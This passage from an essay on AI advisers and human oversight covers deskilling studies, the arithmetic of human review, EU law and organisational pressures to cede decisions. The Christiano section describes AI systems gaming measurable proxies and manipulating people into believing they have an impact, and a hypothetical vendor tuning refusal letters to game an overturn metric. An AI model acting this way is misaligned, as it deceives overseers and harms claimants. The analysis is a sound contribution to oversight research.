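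*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in doctors' ability to detect adenomas without AI at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination units. The study covered three years and 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change.

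The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that this study covered one centre, left out beginners and had developers of the AI system on its research team. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without AI, and suggest that AI distracts them with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers, in *Reply to Henry and East*, give the numbers as 31 without AI and 16 with it, and think unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause. If they are right, the matching did not make the two groups fully comparable.

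A newer Norwegian trial followed the same doctors before, during and after a period with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. Experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

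| Study | When doctors worked without AI | What researchers counted | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On days between AI days, over three months | Adenomas of any size | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | In units without AI, over three years | Adenomas of any size | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | After AI had gone | Growths of at least 5 mm | No significant change |

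The results could all be correct. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may disappear if the AI is removed entirely. They mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was on, so some doctors may get used to waiting for the AI's marker. Such a habit would still cause harm when an AI system fails, but it would be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The habit doesn't explain the Japanese result, since those doctors also worked both with and without AI. Pedersen and colleagues argue that three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss in the Japanese group.

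The size of the growths may also matter. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), so any loss was probably in less serious growths, and the Norwegian count left out the smallest ones. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it much. Even so, their results do not rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for their detection rate after AI extends down to roughly 23%.

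### Giving up sooner

Experiments with chat assistants allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can randomly assign who gets one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 recruits and analyses the results of 1,058 of them. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 had the solutions in advance. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

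| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

(The columns headed "after using AI" include a few people who had the AI available but didn't use it.)

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI helped weak participants reach three. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test taken before any participant had access to the AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was significant in the reading experiment.

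How well people solved problems alone seemed to depend on how they had used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly on the first test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect other differences between the people in each group.

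Much of the gap may be practice that the AI users missed, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just worked on 11 problems by themselves and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. Liu and colleagues also propose that after a run of instant answers, working alone starts to feel like more effort. This would matter in the benefits office, where giving up on a hard file means signing the recommendation. But participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the researchers tested them immediately, so it isn't known how long the effect lasts or whether people with more at stake would also give up.

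### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The older officers in the benefits office may have lost the ability to decide without the adviser, and could perhaps recover it with practice. The newer officers never had it and would have to learn it, possibly from colleagues who have stopped using it.

Researchers can easily fail to notice that people never acquired a skill. The Polish and Norwegian studies compared doctors with their own earlier results, which works for people who already had the skill. Beginners should instead be compared with people who trained without AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using AI as before, but the study had no comparison group to show how much they might have improved without it.

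The few direct comparisons disagree. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them partly reduced the harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. Beginners may also learn much more about what an adenoma looks like from a marker on the screen than students learn about fractions from a finished answer.

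### Which skills matter for authority

People have given up many skills without losing control of anything important. Few sailors can navigate by the stars, but this hardly matters if they have a second satellite receiver and can tell when the first has failed. The same may be becoming true of pilots and radio-beacon navigation. But pilots still need to check one altimeter against another, because a pilot who doesn't has given up control of the altitude to whichever altimeter she happens to be reading.

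To keep authority over decisions, a person needs the skills to notice that the adviser is wrong and to decide what to do instead. An officer can probably forget how to work out a weekly payment by hand without losing authority, since any calculator can check the sum. Losing the ability to read a raw file matters more, because she may have no other way to find a ground of appeal that the adviser's summary left out.

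People may not be able to keep the skill of judging decisions once they stop making them. A director who has never decided an appeal could still learn how often the adviser errs by comparing its recommendations with later court rulings. But an officer needs to know whether the recommendation on a particular file is right, and an average error rate can't show that. Bainbridge thought that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, which suggests that officers who never decide appeals will also become poor judges of recommendations. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is inadequate, the person monitoring it has no good basis for choosing which decisions to accept.

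Lost skill also makes a drift of authority harder to reverse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it makes checking more difficult. If a software update lowered the adviser's congruence with the officers from 0.95 to 0.5, then on the earlier figures officers would again find it worth fully checking 60% of files. If lack of practice had made checking twice as difficult, they would stop at 30%. This assumes that they notice the change, which also takes skill.

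### Practice without the adviser

The usual proposal is regular practice with the machine off. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled work with the AI off and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. They regard some shift of skills as harmless, since a doctor who searches less for growths might focus instead on exposing more of the bowel wall.

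The proposal is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it. Whether they lost skill or only picked up a bad habit, working unaided almost half of the time did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also kept working without AI, and their detection rate held up, so unaided work may help in some conditions.

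Seven of the 16 pilots in the 747 simulator said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training. They handled the failures no better than the other nine pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines have pilots rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare them for an unfamiliar one.

A lack of feedback is probably part of the problem. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI doesn't find out. The benefits office could give its officers closed cases that a court has since ruled on, have them decide from the raw documents, and then show them the ruling. This would also avoid practising on open claims, where claimants would get more wrong decisions if the officers are less accurate than the adviser.

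Officers might welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the plant to manual.

Exercises of this kind can't cover unforeseen faults, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. An automated system that rarely needs help also gives its operators almost no practice on the job, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

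## Can a human reviewer still act as a check?

Many laws and company policies rely on *human oversight*, in which a person reviews what a system recommends or does and can stop or change it. Even a reviewer who has kept her skills can be a poor safeguard, because whenever she overrules the AI adviser, she may be replacing a right decision with a wrong one.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the adviser in the benefits office gets 10 of 1,000 appeals wrong, and an officer reviews all 1,000. She catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the sound recommendations. She therefore corrects four errors and misses six, but adds about 20 of her own (2% of 990). The office ends up with about 26 wrong decisions, compared with 10 if she had signed everything unread.

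Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the officer corrects, and f the share of sound ones that she spoils. Review removes cp errors per appeal and adds f(1 − p), so it helps only if c/f is greater than (1 − p)/p. The ratio c/f measures how well she tells bad recommendations from good ones. Hers is 20, but an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time calls for more than 99. The same officer would be useful with a worse adviser:

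| Adviser's errors in 1,000 | Officer corrects | Officer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 20 | about 21 |

The reviewer does as much good as harm when the adviser makes about 48 errors in 1,000. If the adviser improves, her reviews could therefore do a lot of good in the first year and net harm some years later, even if her own judgement stayed the same.

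Catching more errors would not be enough to fix this. If the reviewer caught all 10 but still overruled 2% of the sound recommendations, she would introduce about 20 new errors. Overruling fewer sound recommendations would help more. If she caught only 40% of the errors but overruled just 0.2% of the sound recommendations, about eight errors would remain in total.

This count treats all errors as equally bad. With 10 errors in 1,000, review would still be worthwhile if each error she corrected was more than about five times as serious as each one she added. The office could get closer to that ratio by letting officers overrule refusals but not grants, because their mistakes would then cost public money but would not leave anyone without an income.

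Real reviewers can be worse than this imaginary officer at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the AI's answers were right 87.5% of the time. The reported counts imply that the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. That makes c/f about 3.2, and a reviewer with that ratio improves on an adviser only if the adviser is wrong in more than about 24% of cases. This one was wrong in 12.5%, so the doctors finished with 128 wrong answers, compared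 with the 92 they would have had by accepting every recommendation.

### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

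The average combines two opposite results. People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same set-up for several tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

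The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. To improve on the AI's accuracy, they had to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. They did this only in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The pattern has held for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. The researchers checked the agents' work on small samples. People with AI did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments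 may also have differed in other ways.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is also demanding, because researchers can identify the better one after seeing the results. An office has to know in advance whether its staff or its adviser will judge better.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the medical trial mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who could use it. The estimates were imprecise. GPT-4's lead over doctors without it had a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 percentage points, and the interval for the benefit of giving doctors access ran from a loss of four points to a gain of eight. The doctors didn't simply ignore the tool, since all 22 whose transcripts survived had used it.

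Later trials found larger benefits. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 also took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and commented on the differences.

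| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

(Everett and colleagues tested two ways of working, and they give the AI's own score as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results. It came from only 30 responses and did not differ significantly from the scores of doctors who used the AI.)

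Better design seems to have brought doctors closer to the AI's level, but they didn't beat it in any of these trials. The doctors were using GPT-4 or Llama 4 Scout, which are much weaker than current models. When Chanda and colleagues gave a larger set of similar questions to GPT-5, already an older model, it got 93% right. Doctors would need a c/f above 13 to improve on that.

### A different division of labour in breast screening

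The Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, used AI partly to decide where radiologists should spend their time. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In MASAI, the AI gave each one a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image.

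The trial's earlier results showed that screening with AI found more cancers with 44% less reading, but not whether it was missing dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) examined this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

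Sánchez suggests that AI helped here and not in the Goh trial because a radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, while checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an adviser that points to a missing payslip may be more useful to a benefits officer than one that recommends a ruling.

MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, and had no group in which AI read alone. It therefore shows that AI-supported reading did better than two radiologists, but not how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected. The trial also gave the AI some authority, because the AI's score determined which women got a second reader. But unlike the benefits office, the researchers granted this authority openly, under a fixed rule, and measured the results.

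### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. It seems an organisation could easily avoid the prohibition by having somebody sign each decision.

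The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, the National Law Review reports. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also worried that people would otherwise lose their right to learn how the score worked. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the prohibition on automated decisions applies even if nobody invokes it.

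In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court gave more weight to the score's real authority than to the bank's formal authority. The same reasoning could apply to the benefits office, where officers sign every recommendation. But the ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it is less clear how the reasoning applies when an official in the same organisation reviews each case. European data protection authorities have separately advised that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human involvement is only a token gesture.

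Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

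Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the list includes some systems that control access to essential public services, so it would probably cover an AI benefits adviser. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

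One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared.

Article 14 lists the right abilities, but it doesn't set the share of errors that reviewers must catch or the share of sound recommendations they may wrongly overrule. The officer who turned 10 errors into 26 might still satisfy every item on the list, since she could understand the adviser, know about automation bias and use her power to overrule.

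### Reviewers in name only

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial tools, because an agency can answer objections by promising that a person will have the final say, without making the tool any safer. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review before adopting the algorithm.

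Green's first point fits the experiments in which the AI was the better judge, but not the bird experiment. The second is harder to test because nobody knows which tools agencies would have dropped if they could not have promised human review. Still, the benefits office shows how such a promise could help keep a tool in use. A director could truthfully tell claimants that an officer signs every decision, and most claimants would probably assume that the officer had read the file.

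A person can sign off a decision with almost no review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A tool called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the procedure, and doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. PxDx was rule-based and not an AI system in the current sense. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and took place after patients had received care.

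If the workload leaves a reviewer no time for judgement, simple rules can evidently displace it as thoroughly as an advanced model can. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Managers have long had to ask how many people one person can supervise, a number known as the *span of control*. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations also need to establish how many AI agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

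A reviewer who has no real control may still take the blame. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish named this the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France 447, where public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how the automation had shaped their situation.

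In the benefits office, an officer signs the letter to a claimant who wrongly loses an appeal. The officer may have had four minutes and a one-page summary, but she is the easiest person to discipline. The vendor that built the adviser and the director who set the caseload are further from the decision. Doctors face a similar problem. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a right recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information.

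### Why keep a reviewer at all?

The arithmetic so far uses a constant error rate of 10 in 1,000 for the adviser. But a faulty update or a change in the law could suddenly make that rate much higher, and then a reviewer who is usually a slight hindrance would become valuable.

Suppose an update raises the adviser's errors from 10 to 300 in 1,000. The same officer would correct 120 of them and add 14, which leaves 194. Her review would therefore reduce errors by 106 that month, whereas in a normal month it increases them by 16. On these numbers, if failures on this scale happened more than about once every eight months, her review would prevent more errors than it added. It could also shorten the failure, because a manager who tracked how often she overruled the adviser would see the rate rise from about 24 a month to 134 and could stop the adviser within days.

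Reviewers may also know things the adviser doesn't. An officer who has met the claimant, or knows that a local employer issues misleading payslips, has evidence that isn't in the file. People probably had a similar advantage in the bird example, where they noticed things the AI missed. And where the law or public opinion rules out full automation, people must decide with or without AI, and they usually do better with it.

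This is a good argument for oversight, but it depends on reviewers noticing when a system fails, and they don't always. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge its overall accuracy. An alarm based on how often reviewers overrule a system therefore needs someone to collect the figures from all of them, and it fails entirely if they approve everything.

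### Ways to improve review

Organisations could have people decide before they see the advice, so that the adviser can't influence their first judgement, but the evidence that this improves final decisions is weak. In the Everett trial, doctors who made their own diagnosis first scored 82%, and those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI's opinion was not fully independent either, as Everett and colleagues saw signs that it drifted towards the doctor's answer when it received that answer along with the case.

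The doctors in the Chanda study also answered first. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor still switched to a wrong answer. Citations seem to have contributed. Doctors switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer, but in only two of the other 25. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random.

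Having the human reviewer and the AI judge each case separately may work better if neither can discard the other's judgement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had been concerned. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. But it saves no reading time, and an office that bought an AI adviser to shorten its queue may not want to pay for it.

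Planting errors in the recommendations measures how many errors reviewers catch, and might also help them catch more. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planting makes errors less rare, so officers might look harder. But later work by the same group found that people who see more targets also raise more false alarms. If planted errors raised the officer's catch rate from 40% to 80%, but also led her to overrule 4% of sound recommendations, the final decisions would contain about 42 errors instead of 26. A test programme therefore has to include sound recommendations and count how many she wrongly overrules.

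Reviewing only flagged cases can reduce errors, provided that the flags are good. Suppose the adviser flags the 100 appeals it is least sure about, and these contain seven of its 10 errors. The error rate among them is 7%, above the officer's break-even point of about 4.8%. With her original catch rate of 40%, she would leave about nine errors in total, slightly fewer than the adviser alone. If having more time per file let her catch 80% of the flagged errors, she would leave about six.

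No one would review the three errors outside the flagged group, and breast screening shows that such errors are a real concern. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian mammograms to test the software version from MASAI. The software gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight scored lower. It gave that score to only 45% of interval cancers, which screening had not found. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but did not improve the second. MASAI guarded against such errors by having a radiologist read every low-scoring image once.

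The benefits office could instead check a random sample of the unflagged appeals to estimate how many errors the flags miss. But no officer would decide the rest, even formally, so under Article 22 the office would probably need a law that allows it to decide those appeals automatically.

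## Why would organisations give up decisions they could keep?

The benefits office could keep control by employing enough officers to read every file and protecting those who overrule the adviser. Four pressures push a single organisation to give up control instead: rivals decide faster and more cheaply, decisions outnumber what its staff can read, employees risk more blame for overruling the adviser than for following it, and managers stop paying for human expertise once they expect automation. These pressures can shift decisions to the adviser even if everyone involved would prefer to keep control.

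### Faster and cheaper rivals

Suppose two insurers use the same AI adviser, and one of them pays people £15 per claim to check the adviser's recommendations. Checking prevents one wrong refusal in every 100 claims, and a wrong refusal costs a customer £2,000, so the average check saves customers £20 and they ought to be willing to pay for it. But people choosing an insurer can compare prices and waiting times much more easily than wrong refusals. The insurer that checks loses business until it stops, and customers of both firms end up worse off than if both had checked.

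If checking prevented only one wrong refusal in 200 claims, it would save customers £10 and cost £15, so dropping it would be sensible. Competition moves authority to the adviser whether or not dropping the check is sensible. This shift does harm mainly where customers can't see how good the decisions are.

A firm in this position has reason to want rules that also bind its rivals. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. That same weekend, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. Public bodies such as the benefits office have no direct rivals, but a ministry might compare offices by cost and waiting time and press the slow ones to catch up.

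### More decisions than staff can read

If the office's twenty officers each work 160 hours a month and need 80 minutes to read an eighty-page file, together they can read 2,400 files a month, which is plenty for 1,000 appeals. If claimants start writing their appeals with chat systems and the number rises to 10,000 a month, the officers have about 19 minutes for each file. The office would need 84 officers to read everything. Otherwise it has to let the adviser condense the files or pick out the ones worth reading, and either gives the adviser influence over the decision before an officer starts on the case.

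Automation can also add to the volume, because work that used to be too expensive becomes affordable. Until June 2026, the coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). By October the average was 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. A researcher who did nothing all day but check this work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. (Running time is only a rough guide to how much there is to check, since a long run may produce a short result.)

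Some of the checking may then happen after publication. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

The cost of checking AI systems could also favour people. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring may make an AI system more expensive than a human delegate for high-stakes tasks. This would slow the handover where mistakes matter most, but only in organisations that budget for the monitoring. Otherwise, the AI system would still look cheaper.

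### Unequal blame

An officer who follows a wrong recommendation can point out that the adviser made it and that her colleagues would have signed it too. If she overrules a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. Let p be her estimate of the probability that the adviser is wrong about an appeal. Let the blame be 1 for wrongly following the adviser and k for wrongly overruling it. Her expected blame is then p if she follows the adviser and k(1 − p) if she overrules it. To minimise blame, she should overrule only if p is at least k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% if both mistakes bring equal blame, and 80% if wrongly overruling brings four times as much.

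Suppose she is 70% sure that the adviser is wrong in each of 100 appeals, and her confidence is accurate. If she overrules the adviser every time, she gets 30 appeals wrong and receives 120 units of blame. If she signs every time, she gets 70 wrong but receives only 70 units. She therefore has a reason to sign even when she thinks the adviser is probably wrong, although doing so leads to 40 more wrong decisions.

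Unequal blame also raises the amount of evidence she needs. In the earlier example, an officer who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 95% of the time, and the odds are nearly five to one against her. Blame multiplies those odds by k:

| Blame for wrongly overruling, relative to wrongly following | How sure she must be that the adviser is wrong | Evidence needed, adviser 95% accurate | Evidence needed, adviser 99% accurate |
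|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| Twice | 67% | 10 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Four times | 80% | 19 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Nine times | 90% | 43 to 1 | 223 to 1 |

(The last two columns give how much more likely the evidence must be if she is right than if the adviser is right.)

Organisations can give up decisions without anyone intending it. Suppose an office punishes officers equally for wrongly overruling the adviser and for wrongly following it, but audits 40% of the decisions in which they overruled it and 10% of those in which they followed it. An officer's expected blame for wrongly overruling is then four times as high, which gives her a reason to defer to the adviser. The office could remove this difference by auditing both kinds of decision at the same rate.

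The factor of four is an illustration, and some workplaces may blame people more for wrongly following an adviser than for wrongly overruling it. Doctors, for instance, may also be liable for following a wrong recommendation. If the officer's penalty for wrongly following were four times her penalty for wrongly overruling, she would overrule the adviser whenever she thought it at least 20% likely to be wrong, and would reject many correct recommendations.

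A high threshold for overruling recommendations can help if officers are overconfident. The reviewer who turned 10 errors into 26 did so by overruling too many sound recommendations, and some fear of blame might have stopped her. But that fear would also discourage a colleague whose doubts were well founded.

### Budgets that anticipate automation

Managers can start cutting human expertise before an AI adviser is good enough to replace it. Suppose training an officer to decide appeals from the raw file costs £40,000 and improves her decisions by an amount worth £10,000 a year. Over a ten-year career, the training is worthwhile. But a manager who expects to automate the work in three years counts only £30,000 of benefit and cancels the training. Potential recruits who share the manager's expectation may also avoid the job. If the adviser then turns out worse than expected, the office may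 have to use it anyway, because too few people can do the work.

Experienced officers are also hard to justify in an annual budget because the organisation pays them every year, but their value as a safeguard is greatest in the rare month when the AI adviser fails.

OpenAI's researchers provide some early evidence of this pressure. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in return for three months of access to the most advanced agents, according to The Rundown AI. The question was hypothetical, and saying this in a survey is much easier than dismissing colleagues. According to OpenAI's September report, several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at this troubleshooting. One team stopped holding sessions so that it could work on other improvements. This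 was probably sensible, but it leaves people fewer chances to learn from each other how the systems work.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Managers can measure cost, waiting time and headcount much more easily than good judgement. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano built a wider argument on this kind of difference in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay's first part describes a world in which nobody has solved *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want.

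A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can soon count the votes. It can't learn that way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for any goal that people can measure quickly. Institutions therefore become much better at pursuing measurable stand-ins, or *proxies*, for what people care about.

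Proxies stop reflecting the goals they stand for when they are pursued hard enough. A police force might begin by preventing crime, and later find that it can raise the public's reported sense of security more easily by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this task eventually to become too complicated for human reasoning, so that people hand it to AI systems which also pursue something measurable. In his scenario, countries that try to stop the process fall behind economically and militarily. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

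The benefits office could have a small version of this problem. Its director might judge the adviser by the share of refusals that courts later overturn. If the vendor tunes the adviser's refusal letters to lower that share, the letters may discourage claimants with strong cases from going to court. The director still sets the targets and sees them met, but has less and less effect on whether claimants get what they are legally entitled to. Investors in Christiano's essay end up in a similar position, surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they are having an impact.

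Carl Shulman objected in the essay's comments that this halfway state would be unstable. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to make better ones and to reverse most of the damage. If people had already lost the power to reverse it, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano had written earlier in the exchange that, in his median expectation, people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He had also accepted that the period he described could be brief.

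Shulman's objection is a good reason to doubt that a whole society would stay in this state for long, but it has less force for a single office. A capable AI system could find the discouraging letters, but somebody would have to suspect a problem and pay for the search when the director's figures look excellent. However, the essay offers an argument and no data. An office could also protect itself fairly cheaply by having a lawyer review a random sample of refusals, including those that claimants never took to court.

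### How much AI laboratories have handed over

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems face these pressures early, and they have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Most of the figures are about *tasks*, which here means pieces of work that someone has already chosen, such as fixing a program. A *decision* is a choice about what to work on, what to spend or what to release.

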